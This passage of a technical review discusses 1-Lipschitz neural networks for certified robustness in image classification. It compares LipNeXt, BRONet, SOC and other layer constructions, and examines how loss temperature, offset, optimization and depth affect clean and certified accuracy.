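LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet at 36/255 depends even more on which BRONet it is compared with. LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points more than BRONet trained with two million of them. It has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. LipNeXt with one billion parameters falls 0.4 points short of the BRONet trained with generated images. The larger LipNeXt has a wider lead in clean accuracy, at 4.7 points. Training LipNeXt with generated images might widen both margins, but Hu and colleagues did not do this on ImageNet.

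At radius 1, LipNeXt's 8.2-point improvement is over the 2023 LiResNet, the only earlier network in the comparison, which has about one fortieth as many parameters as LipNeXt. The BRONet paper gives no result at this radius. However, any image certified at radius 1 is also certified at 108/255, where the BRONet with generated images certifies 21.6%, so it can certify at most 21.6% at radius 1. LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, and the true gap between them is probably much larger, because BRONet's certified accuracy was already falling steeply between 72/255 and 108/255. A BRONet trained specifically for radius 1 might do better.

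Hu and colleagues also describe LipNeXt's training speed as on par with earlier work. On one machine with eight H100 processors, they measured 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt, 10.5 for BRONet and 5.3 for the original LiResNet. The larger LipNeXt, which achieved the headline accuracies, takes 17.8 minutes. That is still fast for its size, partly because LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, which the other two designs cannot readily use. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

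The smallest clean gap on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points, comes from a single model. Doubling the parameters from 256 to 512 million raised clean accuracy with generated images by 4.5 points, from 88.2% to 92.7%. Certified accuracy rose by only 2.5 points at 36/255, 0.6 at 72/255 and 0.9 at 108/255, so most of the newly correct predictions have small certified radii. On CIFAR-100, the same doubling added only 1.5 points of clean accuracy but 4.0 certified points at 36/255. Hu and colleagues do not explain why the gains differed so much between the two datasets, and they do not report the spread over repeated runs, whereas Lai and colleagues averaged three runs for their main BRONet results. Until another group trains the 512-million-parameter network, 88.2% is the safer estimate of the clean accuracy 1-Lipschitz networks can reach on CIFAR-10 with generated images, about six points below the ResNeXt.

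## Does the Lipschitz constraint itself rule out high accuracy?

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a network's scores can change, but accuracy depends only on which score is highest. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, concluded that the constraint does not prevent accurate classification, and that the training loss partly caused the low accuracies in earlier papers. Later experiments support this. A 1-Lipschitz network trained only for clean accuracy classifies 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it certifies none of them at a radius of 36/255. It is harder to determine how much accuracy a network must give up to provide useful certificates.

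### Dividing the scores by the Lipschitz constant

Dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision, so its accuracy and its vulnerability to attack stay the same.

For example, suppose L is 100 and a picture scores 12 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". The margin is 8, so the certified radius is 8/(√2 · 100), or 0.057. Dividing the scores by L gives 0.12 and 0.04. The margin is then 0.08 and the certified radius is 0.08/√2, again 0.057. Either way, the radius is smaller than 36/255.

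The argument covers any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant. That includes networks made of ordinary convolutions and activations, but not networks with standard attention layers.

Béthune and colleagues also studied classifiers that choose between two classes by the sign of a single score f(x). If such a classifier is 1-Lipschitz, its certified radius is |f(x)|. They proved that, under a mild condition, every two-class classifier has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart that makes the same decisions and has slope 1 almost everywhere. The counterpart's score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, so each certificate equals the true distance. The constraint therefore limits the slope of the scores but not the shape of the boundary. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit a nearly fractal boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake. Another network reached 99.96%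 accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

### What the argument leaves open

Dividing by L changes only the final scores, so the inner layers may still amplify their inputs. The result therefore does not automatically apply to a network with a constraint on every layer.

For a plain chain of layers with ReLU or MinMax, we can instead divide each weight matrix by its own spectral norm and shrink the biases to match. Scaling the input of ReLU or MinMax by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so this divides all the final scores by the product of the layers' norms and leaves every prediction unchanged. However, that product may be much larger than L. If it is 10,000 in the example, the margin falls to 0.0008 and the certified radius to 0.0006. Limiting each layer's spectral norm to 1 therefore allows the same accuracy as an unconstrained chain, but not necessarily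 the same certificates. Orthogonal layers are more restrictive because all their singular values must equal 1, and the division generally leaves some below 1.

Béthune and colleagues also use different constraints in their theory and their experiments. They prove that a 1-Lipschitz network can separate any two classes that lie some distance apart, using the approximation theorem for networks with limits on the rows of their matrices. But they trained networks with orthogonal matrices, which the theorem does not cover.

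Even if an accurate network exists, training may not find it. Training minimizes a loss, and the usual losses depend on the size of the scores. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, the cross-entropy loss for the picture is 0.0003 with the original scores and 0.654 after division. The rescaled classifier makes all the same decisions as the original, but its loss on this picture is close to the 0.693 it would get by answering "50% cat, 50% dog".

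### How offset and temperature set the trade-off

Cross-entropy first converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Brau and colleagues give the version used for Lipschitz networks:

loss = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y).

Here F(x) is the vector of scores, y is the correct class, and e_y is a vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. The loss subtracts the offset m from the correct class's score, so the correct class stays ahead only if its original margin is greater than m. A typical choice for m is √2 · ε, the margin that a 1-Lipschitz network needs for a certified radius of ε. The temperature t sets the scale for margins in the loss.

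With two classes and margin M, the loss is t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)). Its slope with respect to M has size

1/(1 + exp((M − m)/t)),

which measures how strongly training pushes to increase the margin of that image. With an offset of 0, the push depends on the temperature as follows.

| Margin of the image | Push at temperature 1 | Push at temperature 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (misclassified) | 0.55 | 0.998 |
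| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.0000001 |

At temperature 1, an image with a comfortable margin contributes more than two thirds as much gradient as a misclassified image. Training then raises the average margin, even if this leaves some images misclassified. At temperature 1/32, nearly all the gradient comes from images that are misclassified or close to the boundary, which favours clean accuracy. An offset moves the point at which the gradient fades, so that correctly classified images with small margins also contribute.

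Béthune and colleagues blamed the default temperature of 1 for part of the poor accuracy reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network that had no residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. (Their own temperature multiplies the scores instead of dividing them, so a high value in their paper is a low value here.)

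At a very high temperature, minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the average score, where scores count as positive on the correct side of the boundary and negative on the wrong side. This can lower accuracy. Suppose that class A has 60% of its images at position 0 on a line and 40% at position 2, while class B has 40% at position 1 and 60% at position 3. A zigzag function that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 classifies every image correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, and its average score is 0.5. The straight line f(x) = 1.5 − x has an average score of 0.7, the highest that any 1-Lipschitz function can reach, because it gives the large groups at 0 and 3 a certified radius of 1.5. But it misclassifies the images at 1 and 2, which make up 40% of the total. Shifting the line up or down keeps the average at 0.7 and never brings the error below 20%. Béthune and colleagues proved that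 in other cases the error can come arbitrarily close to one half, even though the classes do not overlap.

The temperature matters much less for an unconstrained network, because training can scale up its scores by enlarging its weights. Béthune and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of such a network grows without limit as training drives the cross-entropy loss to zero. When they trained one on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while its validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

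### Other losses for large margins

Several other losses reward margins up to a target. The table gives them for a 1-Lipschitz network, where p is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, √2·ε − M) |
| Cross-entropy with offset and temperature | −t · log p |
| GloRo | −log[exp(F_y) / (Σ_j exp(F_j) + exp(F_⊥))] |
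| EMMA | −log[exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ_(j≠y) exp(F_j + m_j))] |
| Logit annealing | −t · (1 − p)^β · log p |

The hinge loss is zero once an image reaches the target margin. Cross-entropy with offset √2·ε approaches the hinge loss as the temperature falls to zero. Béthune and colleagues also tested HKR, a loss that adds a reward for the average score to the hinge loss. On CIFAR-10, they could trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy by tuning any of the three losses.

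In GloRo's formula, F_⊥ is the score of the "not certified" output, which here equals the second-highest score plus √2·ε.

EMMA, introduced with LiResNet, gives each rival class its own offset m_j. According to Brau and colleagues, these offsets depend on which class comes second for the current image, so training with this loss requires the large radius against the close rival rather than against all classes equally.

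Logit annealing, the loss used in BRONet, gives less weight to images that already exceed the target. With β = 2, for example, the additional factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. Logit annealing adds 1.3 points in BRONet's ImageNet ablation, a small gain compared with the effects of temperature and offset.

### One network with different Lipschitz constants

Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by a temperature of 1/32 gives the same numbers as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 32. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) therefore dropped the temperature and varied the constant. They trained constrained versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, as well as an ordinary ResNet-18 with and without adversarial training. The attacks had a radius of 0.5, about 3.5 times the certificates' radius. All accuracies are in %.

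| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |
| Unconstrained | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarially trained | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |

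Dividing the scores of the network trained with L = 128 by 128 gives a 1-Lipschitz network with 88.6% clean accuracy. The network trained with L = 1 is almost 30 points less accurate than the unconstrained one. Training with L = 128 recovers about 25 of those points by allowing larger scores in the loss. The remaining 4.4 points may come from differences in architecture, difficulty in training, or a Lipschitz constant that is still too small for the loss.

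L = 4 is better than L = 1 in every column, so L = 1 is not even a good compromise. Above L = 4, clean accuracy rises by another 10 points, but certified accuracy falls from 62.1% to 0.8%. Much of this fall comes from images that lack a certificate but still withstand attacks. At L = 128, about a third of the images withstand attacks of radius 0.5, but hardly any have a certificate even at the much smaller radius used for certification.

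LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) chooses the constant L automatically to calibrate the network's probabilities, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, it uses held-out images to find the number T that gives the best calibration when the scores are divided by it, then replaces L with L/T. This tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident (T > 1) and loosens it if the network is underconfident (T < 1). Once L settles, LiST fixes it and continues training with the held-out images included.

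On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and runs with starting values of L between 0.01 and 10 ended within 3% of one another. L settled at about 25 on CIFAR-100, about 15 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 5.2 with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best-calibrated constant therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

A well-calibrated network can still have weak certificates. With no offset, LiST certifies 34.5% of CIFAR-10 images in the main comparison, though another table in the same paper gives 25.8% for this setting. Both figures are well below the 62.1% certified by the network with L = 4. Raising the offset to 3 brings certified accuracy to 63.1% and keeps the network well calibrated, but lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points. LiST removes the need to search for L, but the user still has to choose the offset.

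### Networks trained for clean accuracy alone

The clearest test of the constraint is to train a 1-Lipschitz network without regard for its certificates. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, the paper that introduced AOC, reports such networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trained with cosine similarity as the loss. This loss depends on the direction of the score vector but not its length, so it does not penalize small margins.

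For certified accuracy, Boissin and colleagues used cross-entropy with an offset of 1.5 · √2 and a temperature of 0.125. They designed a different CIFAR-10 network for each goal, then also trained each network with the other's settings (accuracies in %).

| Network | Trained for | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million parameters | clean accuracy | 91.5 | 0 |
| 2.3 million parameters | robustness | 71 | 47 |
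| 41.3 million parameters | clean accuracy | 85 | 0 |
| 41.3 million parameters | robustness | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Changing the training settings moved the smaller network's clean accuracy by about 20 points. The settings also differ in learning rate, image augmentation and training length, so the loss function does not explain the whole change. The larger network lost only 11 points when trained for robustness, which suggests that architecture affects how much accuracy a network loses in exchange for certificates.

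On ImageNet, the network trained for clean accuracy classifies 68.2% of images correctly and certifies none at 36/255. A similar network trained for robustness reaches 42.1% clean and 26.3% certified accuracy. Both have 53.1 million parameters. The 68.2% is about 8 points below ResNet-50 but 11 points above LipNeXt's best clean accuracy, even though LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. More than half of the 19-point gap between LipNeXt and ResNet-50 is therefore not due to the 1-Lipschitz constraint alone.

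The networks in the published benchmarks lie between these extremes. On CIFAR-10, AOL Large has about 7 points less clean accuracy than CPL XL, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 16 points higher. The two networks differ in their layers as well as their losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Good loss settings do not always carry over from one design to another. When Boissin and colleagues put AOC layers into LiResNet's training recipe, the networks were not accurate enough with the original loss parameters. They divided the parameters by 10 and reached 85.3% clean and 75.0% certified accuracy with generated data.

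*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without convolutions, on CIFAR-10. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, but the bounds on their Lipschitz constants were 15.2 and 7,618.8. These bounds measure length as the root mean square of a vector's entries. With 3,072 inputs and ten scores, they are equivalent to about 0.87 and 435 in Euclidean length.

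The lower bound alone does not show an advantage, because dividing the second network's scores by 501 would give it the same bound without changing its accuracy. Attacks on 2,000 test images provide better evidence, since the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. Newhouse and colleagues did not certify these predictions, and an accuracy of 45% is too low to settle whether highly accurate networks can do the same. Their language models show that combining a low bound with high accuracy can be much harder. A transformer with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text. Matching an unconstrained model's 39.4% required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

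### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

All these experiments leave open whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for any robust classifier, 1-Lipschitz or not. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which it is. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the class with probability p, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise.
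- Each of d weak features is the class multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but when η = 3/√d, the sign of the weak features' average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 2η can give the weak features of class +1 the same distribution as those of class −1.

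An attacked example of class +1 then usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. The 5% of unmodified class −1 examples whose strong feature is misleading look the same. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label most of these −1, so it also labels the attacked examples −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p), which is 19% for 99% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

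They limited how much each feature could change, but the example also works for Euclidean distance. The attack on the weak features has Euclidean length 2η√d = 6. If the strong feature takes the values 10 and −10, reversing it requires a change of 20, so an attack of length 6 cannot reverse it.

The conflict arises because the attack is large enough to turn typical examples of one class into typical examples of the other. The theorem therefore applies to images only if changes within the certified radius can do the same.

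### How far apart are the classes in real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value. The usual attack changes each colour value by at most 8/255, or 0.031, so attacking both images cannot make them identical. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in the datasets they measured, and attributed it to current training methods.

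Euclidean distance is never smaller than the largest difference in any single colour value, so the images are also at least 0.21 apart in Euclidean distance. Certifying two images of different classes at a radius of 36/255 requires them to be at least 0.28 apart, and a radius of 108/255 requires 0.85. The published minimum does not guarantee either distance. But two images that differ by 0.21 in only sixteen of their 3,072 colour values are already about 0.85 apart, so the real distances are probably much larger than necessary.

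When the classes lie at least a distance s apart, a simple formula gives a robust classifier for the sampled images:

f(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest image of class B − distance from x to the nearest image of class A).

Each distance changes by at most as much as x does, so f is 1-Lipschitz. For an image of class A, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least s, so the score is at least s/2. The function therefore classifies every sampled image correctly and certifies each one at radius s/2.

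On a new image, however, this function copies the label of the nearest known image. That method classifies well under half of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when it compares raw pixels. Separation shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the images already sampled, but a useful classifier must also generalize to new ones. Any finite set of distinct images has a positive minimum distance between classes, and unseen images from different classes may be closer than that.

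Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on randomly labeled images, and it learned almost all of the labels. A 1-Lipschitz network can fit such labels because distinct images remain a positive distance apart however they are labeled. Random labels contain no information that could help the network classify a new image.

Béthune and colleagues proved that, with enough training images, the training error of a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a fixed margin is a reliable guide to its test error. The number of images needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They showed that this dimension exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a margin of 0.2 on images with 3,072 colour values, the size of CIFAR images, so the guarantee is of no practical use for CIFAR.

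The ResNet-18 results of Chiron and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much robustness lowers clean accuracy in practice. Adversarial training lowered it from 93.0% to 87.0%, and 61.9% of the images withstood attacks at radius 0.5. The Lipschitz network with the highest accuracy under attack reached only 53.0%, and its clean accuracy was 76.9%, 10 points below that of the adversarially trained network. Stronger attacks might narrow the gap in accuracy under attack, because the adversarially trained network has no certificates. But unless they narrow it a great deal, most of this Lipschitz network's loss in clean accuracy is not necessary for robustness at that radius.

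## Are these networks harder to train?

1-Lipschitz networks take more computation to train than ordinary networks, several methods of constructing their layers can fail numerically, and very deep networks can lose accuracy. Poor training may therefore cause part of the accuracy gap. But changing only the layer construction changes clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two or three points, much less than the gap to unconstrained networks. Difficulties shared by all the constructions could matter more, and we cannot detect those by comparing constructions.

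### What training accuracy can show

A network underfits if it does poorly even on its training images. The optimizer may have missed a good solution, or the network may be too restricted to represent one. A third possible cause, with losses that reward margins, is that the solution with the lowest loss misclassifies some training images. In the earlier example with four groups of points on a line, the straight line with the highest average score misclassifies at least 20% of the points. Low training accuracy is compatible with all three causes. It is more informative to compare the training loss with a loss that the same network is known to be able to reach.

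Few figures of either kind have been published. Hu and colleagues write that Lipschitz models often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100, but they give no training accuracies. They also report that, for larger versions of LipNeXt trained without generated images, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting.

The clearest result on training accuracy comes from Béthune and colleagues, whose 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. Training can therefore find a 1-Lipschitz function that fits almost any labels, as long as tiny margins are allowed. The orthogonal network that reached 91.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained only for clean accuracy also supports this. If optimization difficulty causes much of the accuracy gap, it probably arises when training must also produce large margins.

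*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, the BRONet paper, attributes underfitting to limited capacity instead. Lai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the margin loss over the training images that rises as the family of functions a network can represent gets smaller, and they conclude that the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks hinders fitting. No optimizer could get below this bound, but the theorem alone does not show how close real training comes to it.

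### Orthogonal weights form separate sets

The determinant of an orthogonal matrix is 1 if the matrix is a rotation and −1 if it includes a reflection. The determinant varies continuously with the matrix's entries, so training that keeps the matrix orthogonal and changes it in small steps cannot turn one kind into the other.

Requiring a determinant of 1 does not reduce the set of functions that a dense layer followed by MinMax can compute. Swapping two rows of a matrix reverses the sign of its determinant. If the two rows feed the same MinMax pair, and their biases swap too, the sorted output stays the same. The same is true of LipNeXt's absolute values, because reversing the sign of a row and its bias also reverses the sign of the determinant but does not change the absolute value of the result.

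Li and colleagues showed that orthogonal convolutions split into more disconnected sets, counting 258 for one-dimensional filters of width 3 with 64 channels. Such a filter can shift each channel by zero, one or two pixels, so the shifts of all 64 channels add up to a whole number between 0 and 128. That gives 129 possible totals, each with two signs of the determinant. Swapping channels removes the distinction between the signs but leaves the 129 totals. Because the total shift is a whole number, small training steps cannot change it from its initial value. BCOP fixes it at 64, the middle of the range, because each of its two-pixel pieces shifts half the channels by one pixel.

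Constructions that don't require exact orthogonality avoid this problem. Any matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1 can be gradually changed into any other within that bound, for example by shrinking the first to zero and then growing the second. If the separate sets were a serious obstacle, layers without them should perform clearly better.

### Building the layer again at every step

At every training step, a constructed layer has to compute its constrained weights from free parameters and then pass the gradient back through that computation, whereas an ordinary convolution applies its weights directly. The intermediate results take up memory until the gradient has passed.

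SOC layers are slow to train because each term of their exponential series is a separate convolution with its own contribution to the weight gradient. In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), Singla and Feizi replaced these contributions with a single approximate one. This cut the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 from 156 to 106 seconds in a network with 41 SOC layers. Training evidently does not need the exact gradient, since in networks with 16 or more layers, clean accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points in either direction and certified accuracy at 36/255 fell by at most 1.3 points.

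Limited numerical precision is a separate difficulty. LOT computes an inverse square root by Newton's method, and Lai and colleagues observed that this can fail when the free parameters are badly scaled, even in 64-bit arithmetic. When they started LOT from a standard random initialization instead of the identity, the resulting layer was not orthogonal. They designed BRO to avoid iterative approximation.

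Large models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and time but keeps only two or three significant digits. When Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet on ImageNet in this format, numbers occasionally overflowed, so they went back to 32 bits. BRONet works in the frequency domain with complex numbers, which common software stores as two 32-bit numbers each. This takes about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt trained stably in bfloat16.

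The loss can also make training harder. One earlier loss for these networks subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy, where M is the margin and γ is a constant. This extra term rewards a larger margin only for images the network already classifies correctly, so the gradient jumps whenever an image crosses the decision boundary. Lai and colleagues say they developed logit annealing partly because of this jump and because the extra term tends to dominate the gradient.

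### Training directly on orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt has no free parameters to convert. Its optimizer starts from an orthogonal matrix X and moves it to another orthogonal matrix at each step. Mathematicians call the set of all orthogonal matrices a manifold, a curved surface in the larger space of all matrices. The directions in which X can start to move without leaving the surface form its tangent space. One update works as follows:

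1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss.
2. Project it onto the tangent space by subtracting X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.
3. Multiply the result by Xᵀ, which gives a skew-symmetric matrix.
4. Average it with earlier gradients and rescale its entries, as the standard optimizer Adam does, and multiply by minus the learning rate to get Δ.
5. Replace X with X · exp(Δ).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too. Adam's rescaling does not disturb this, because opposite entries of a skew-symmetric matrix have equal squares and therefore receive the same scaling. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the multiplication by Xᵀ, although the formula it is based on includes it. Without it, exp(Δ) would generally not be orthogonal.)

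Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow. But large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so Δ is small and a few terms of the series suffice. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms from the size of Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

| Size of Δ | Approximation of exp(Δ) |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + Δ + Δ²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | also Δ³/6 |
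| 0.25 to 1 | also Δ⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. SOC cannot use the same shortcut because it takes the exponential of the whole parameter matrix, which may not be small.

In two dimensions, for example, a Δ of size 0.05 corresponds to a rotation by about two degrees. Multiplying by I + Δ alone lengthens every vector by 0.06%, so after 1,000 steps vectors would be 1.87 times their original length. Adding the Δ²/2 term reduces the error to about two parts in ten million per step, or 0.02% after 1,000 steps.

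Two further measures keep the remaining error from building up. At the end of each pass through the training data, the optimizer computes a singular value decomposition and sets all the singular values to 1, which gives the closest orthogonal matrix. It also uses a version of Lookahead, a method that periodically moves the weights back to the midpoint between their current and earlier values. LipNeXt adds up the recent steps Δ, returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum, because the plain average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity and a 90-degree rotation gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length, while LipNeXt's method gives a 45-degree rotation.

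Hu and colleagues removed each measure in turn from the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 figure and then the CIFAR-100 figure, both in percent.

| Optimizer | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.0 / 57.4 | 73.2 / 44.1 | 58.8 / 31.9 | 43.3 / 22.2 |
| No correction after each pass | 84.8 / 57.2 | 72.3 / 43.3 | 57.2 / 31.4 | 42.0 / 21.3 |
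| No Lookahead | 84.4 / 57.4 | 72.4 / 43.5 | 57.8 / 31.4 | 42.7 / 21.7 |

Most of the losses are a point or less. The largest, from dropping the correction, is 1.6 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 72/255. These ablations test the stabilizing measures but do not compare training on the manifold with training free parameters in the same network, which would show whether the optimizer finds better solutions.

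The nearest substitute is the earlier comparison with BRONet, in which a LipNeXt of similar size had slightly lower clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, so there is no sign that LipNeXt's optimizer removes a large obstacle to clean accuracy. Its clearer advantage is speed. A LipNeXt with one billion parameters processes ImageNet slightly faster than a BRONet with 86 million, although 16-bit arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. The optimizer handles only square matrices, so Hu and colleagues replaced the large dense layers at the end of LiResNet with a pooling layer.

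Researchers are developing other optimizers for orthogonal weights. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents Landom+, which lets the weights become slightly non-orthogonal and adds a correction towards orthogonality to each step. In tests on a small network with three orthogonal layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data with ten random starts, Landom+ reached a lower training loss and higher test accuracy than Landing-SGD, an older method of the same type, and took 1.13 times as long. Two competitors that solve an inner optimization problem at each step did about as well as Landom+ but took 2.99 and 4.77 times as long as Landing-SGD.

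This is direct evidence that the optimizer can affect how well an orthogonal network fits its training images. But the network was tiny and trained very briefly, and the advantage might shrink with more passes. Zeng and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy. Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba (2026) derived a formula that replaces such an inner problem, but tested it only on random matrices (*Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update*).

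### Deeper networks that do worse

The best evidence that optimization is a problem comes from Singla and Feizi, who trained SOC networks with 6 to 41 layers on CIFAR-10, first in the usual form and then with a new final classifier and new pooling layers. Certified accuracy is measured at a radius of 36/255, and all figures are in %.

| SOC layers | Clean, usual form | Certified, usual form | Clean, modified | Certified, modified |
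|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.7 | 60.1 | 79.4 | 67.1 |
| 16 | 77.8 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 67.0 |
| 26 | 77.2 | 62.5 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| 31 | 74.4 | 59.7 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| 41 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 78.4 | 65.5 |

In the usual form, going from 16 to 41 layers lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points. A lack of capacity cannot explain this drop, because the deeper network can compute exactly the same function as the shallower one. An SOC layer whose free parameters are all zero returns its input. If that input comes from a MinMax activation, its pairs are already sorted, so the next MinMax does not change them. Inserting such layers into a trained 16-layer network therefore produces a 41-layer network with the same predictions and certificates. Training the 41-layer network from scratch did not find this solution or one as accurate on the test images.

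The two remaining possible explanations are that training got stuck, or that the deeper network fitted the training images better but generalized worse. Training accuracy would show which is right, but Singla and Feizi compare the networks by test accuracy. In 2015, He et al. ruled out the second explanation for ordinary networks without skip connections by showing that a deeper network had a higher error on the training images too.

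Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause here. The SOC layers and MinMax preserve the length of the gradient, apart from small approximation errors, and the networks have five pooling layers at every depth.

The modified networks lose only one point between 16 and 41 layers. Their final classifier is a small network with one hidden layer, which need not be 1-Lipschitz. Everything before it is 1-Lipschitz, so a change to the image moves the classifier's input by at most the same distance. Singla and Feizi can therefore compute a certified radius for the classifier alone and apply it to the image. They also train the classifier on inputs altered by an attack. The new pooling layers replace the maximum of two values with the distance from the pair to a learned shape in the plane. At 41 layers, these changes raise clean accuracy by 7.1 points and certified accuracy by 9.8, compared with 1.7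 and 4.2 points at 16 layers. Much of the accuracy lost with depth can therefore be recovered without changing the convolutions, but the extra layers still bring no gain.

### Seven constructions with equal training time

To find out which construction trains best, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, put seven of them into the same convolutional architecture and trained them with the same loss and optimizer. The networks had no skip connections between layers and no batch normalization, and all used MinMax. (CPL and SLL contain their own activations, but did better in preliminary tests with MinMax added.)

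Prach and colleagues tested four network sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. They trained each network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 processor instead of for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower constructions got fewer passes. For every combination of construction, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the setting with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on a held-out tenth of the training images.

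The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, both in %, after 24 hours of training. Each result is for the network size with the highest certified accuracy for that construction and dataset. Imagenette consists of larger pictures from ten ImageNet classes.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9 / 66.3 | 47.3 / 34.9 | 32.1 / 21.2 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
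| CPL | 76.8 / 65.2 | 45.2 / 33.2 | 29.8 / 20.3 | 86.5 / 82.4 |
| LOT | 76.6 / 64.6 | 45.2 / 32.5 | 32.5 / 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 75.3 / 62.8 | 42.8 / 30.5 | 27.9 / 18.8 | 83.4 / 78.0 |
| AOL | 73.7 / 61.5 | 44.3 / 31.4 | 30.3 / 21.0 | 83.7 / 79.9 |
| BCOP | 74.6 / 61.5 | 43.7 / 31.2 | 27.6 / 17.2 | 84.5 / 80.1 |
| Cayley | 74.2 / 61.1 | 43.9 / 30.5 | 29.6 / 19.5 | 81.2 / 75.8 |

SOC has the highest certified accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny-ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst of the seven constructions differ by 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 5.2 points in certified accuracy. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it is highly accurate and needs few computing resources, and SOC for users with plenty of computing power. They suggest AOL or BCOP for fast predictions, since both run as quickly as ordinary convolutions after training.

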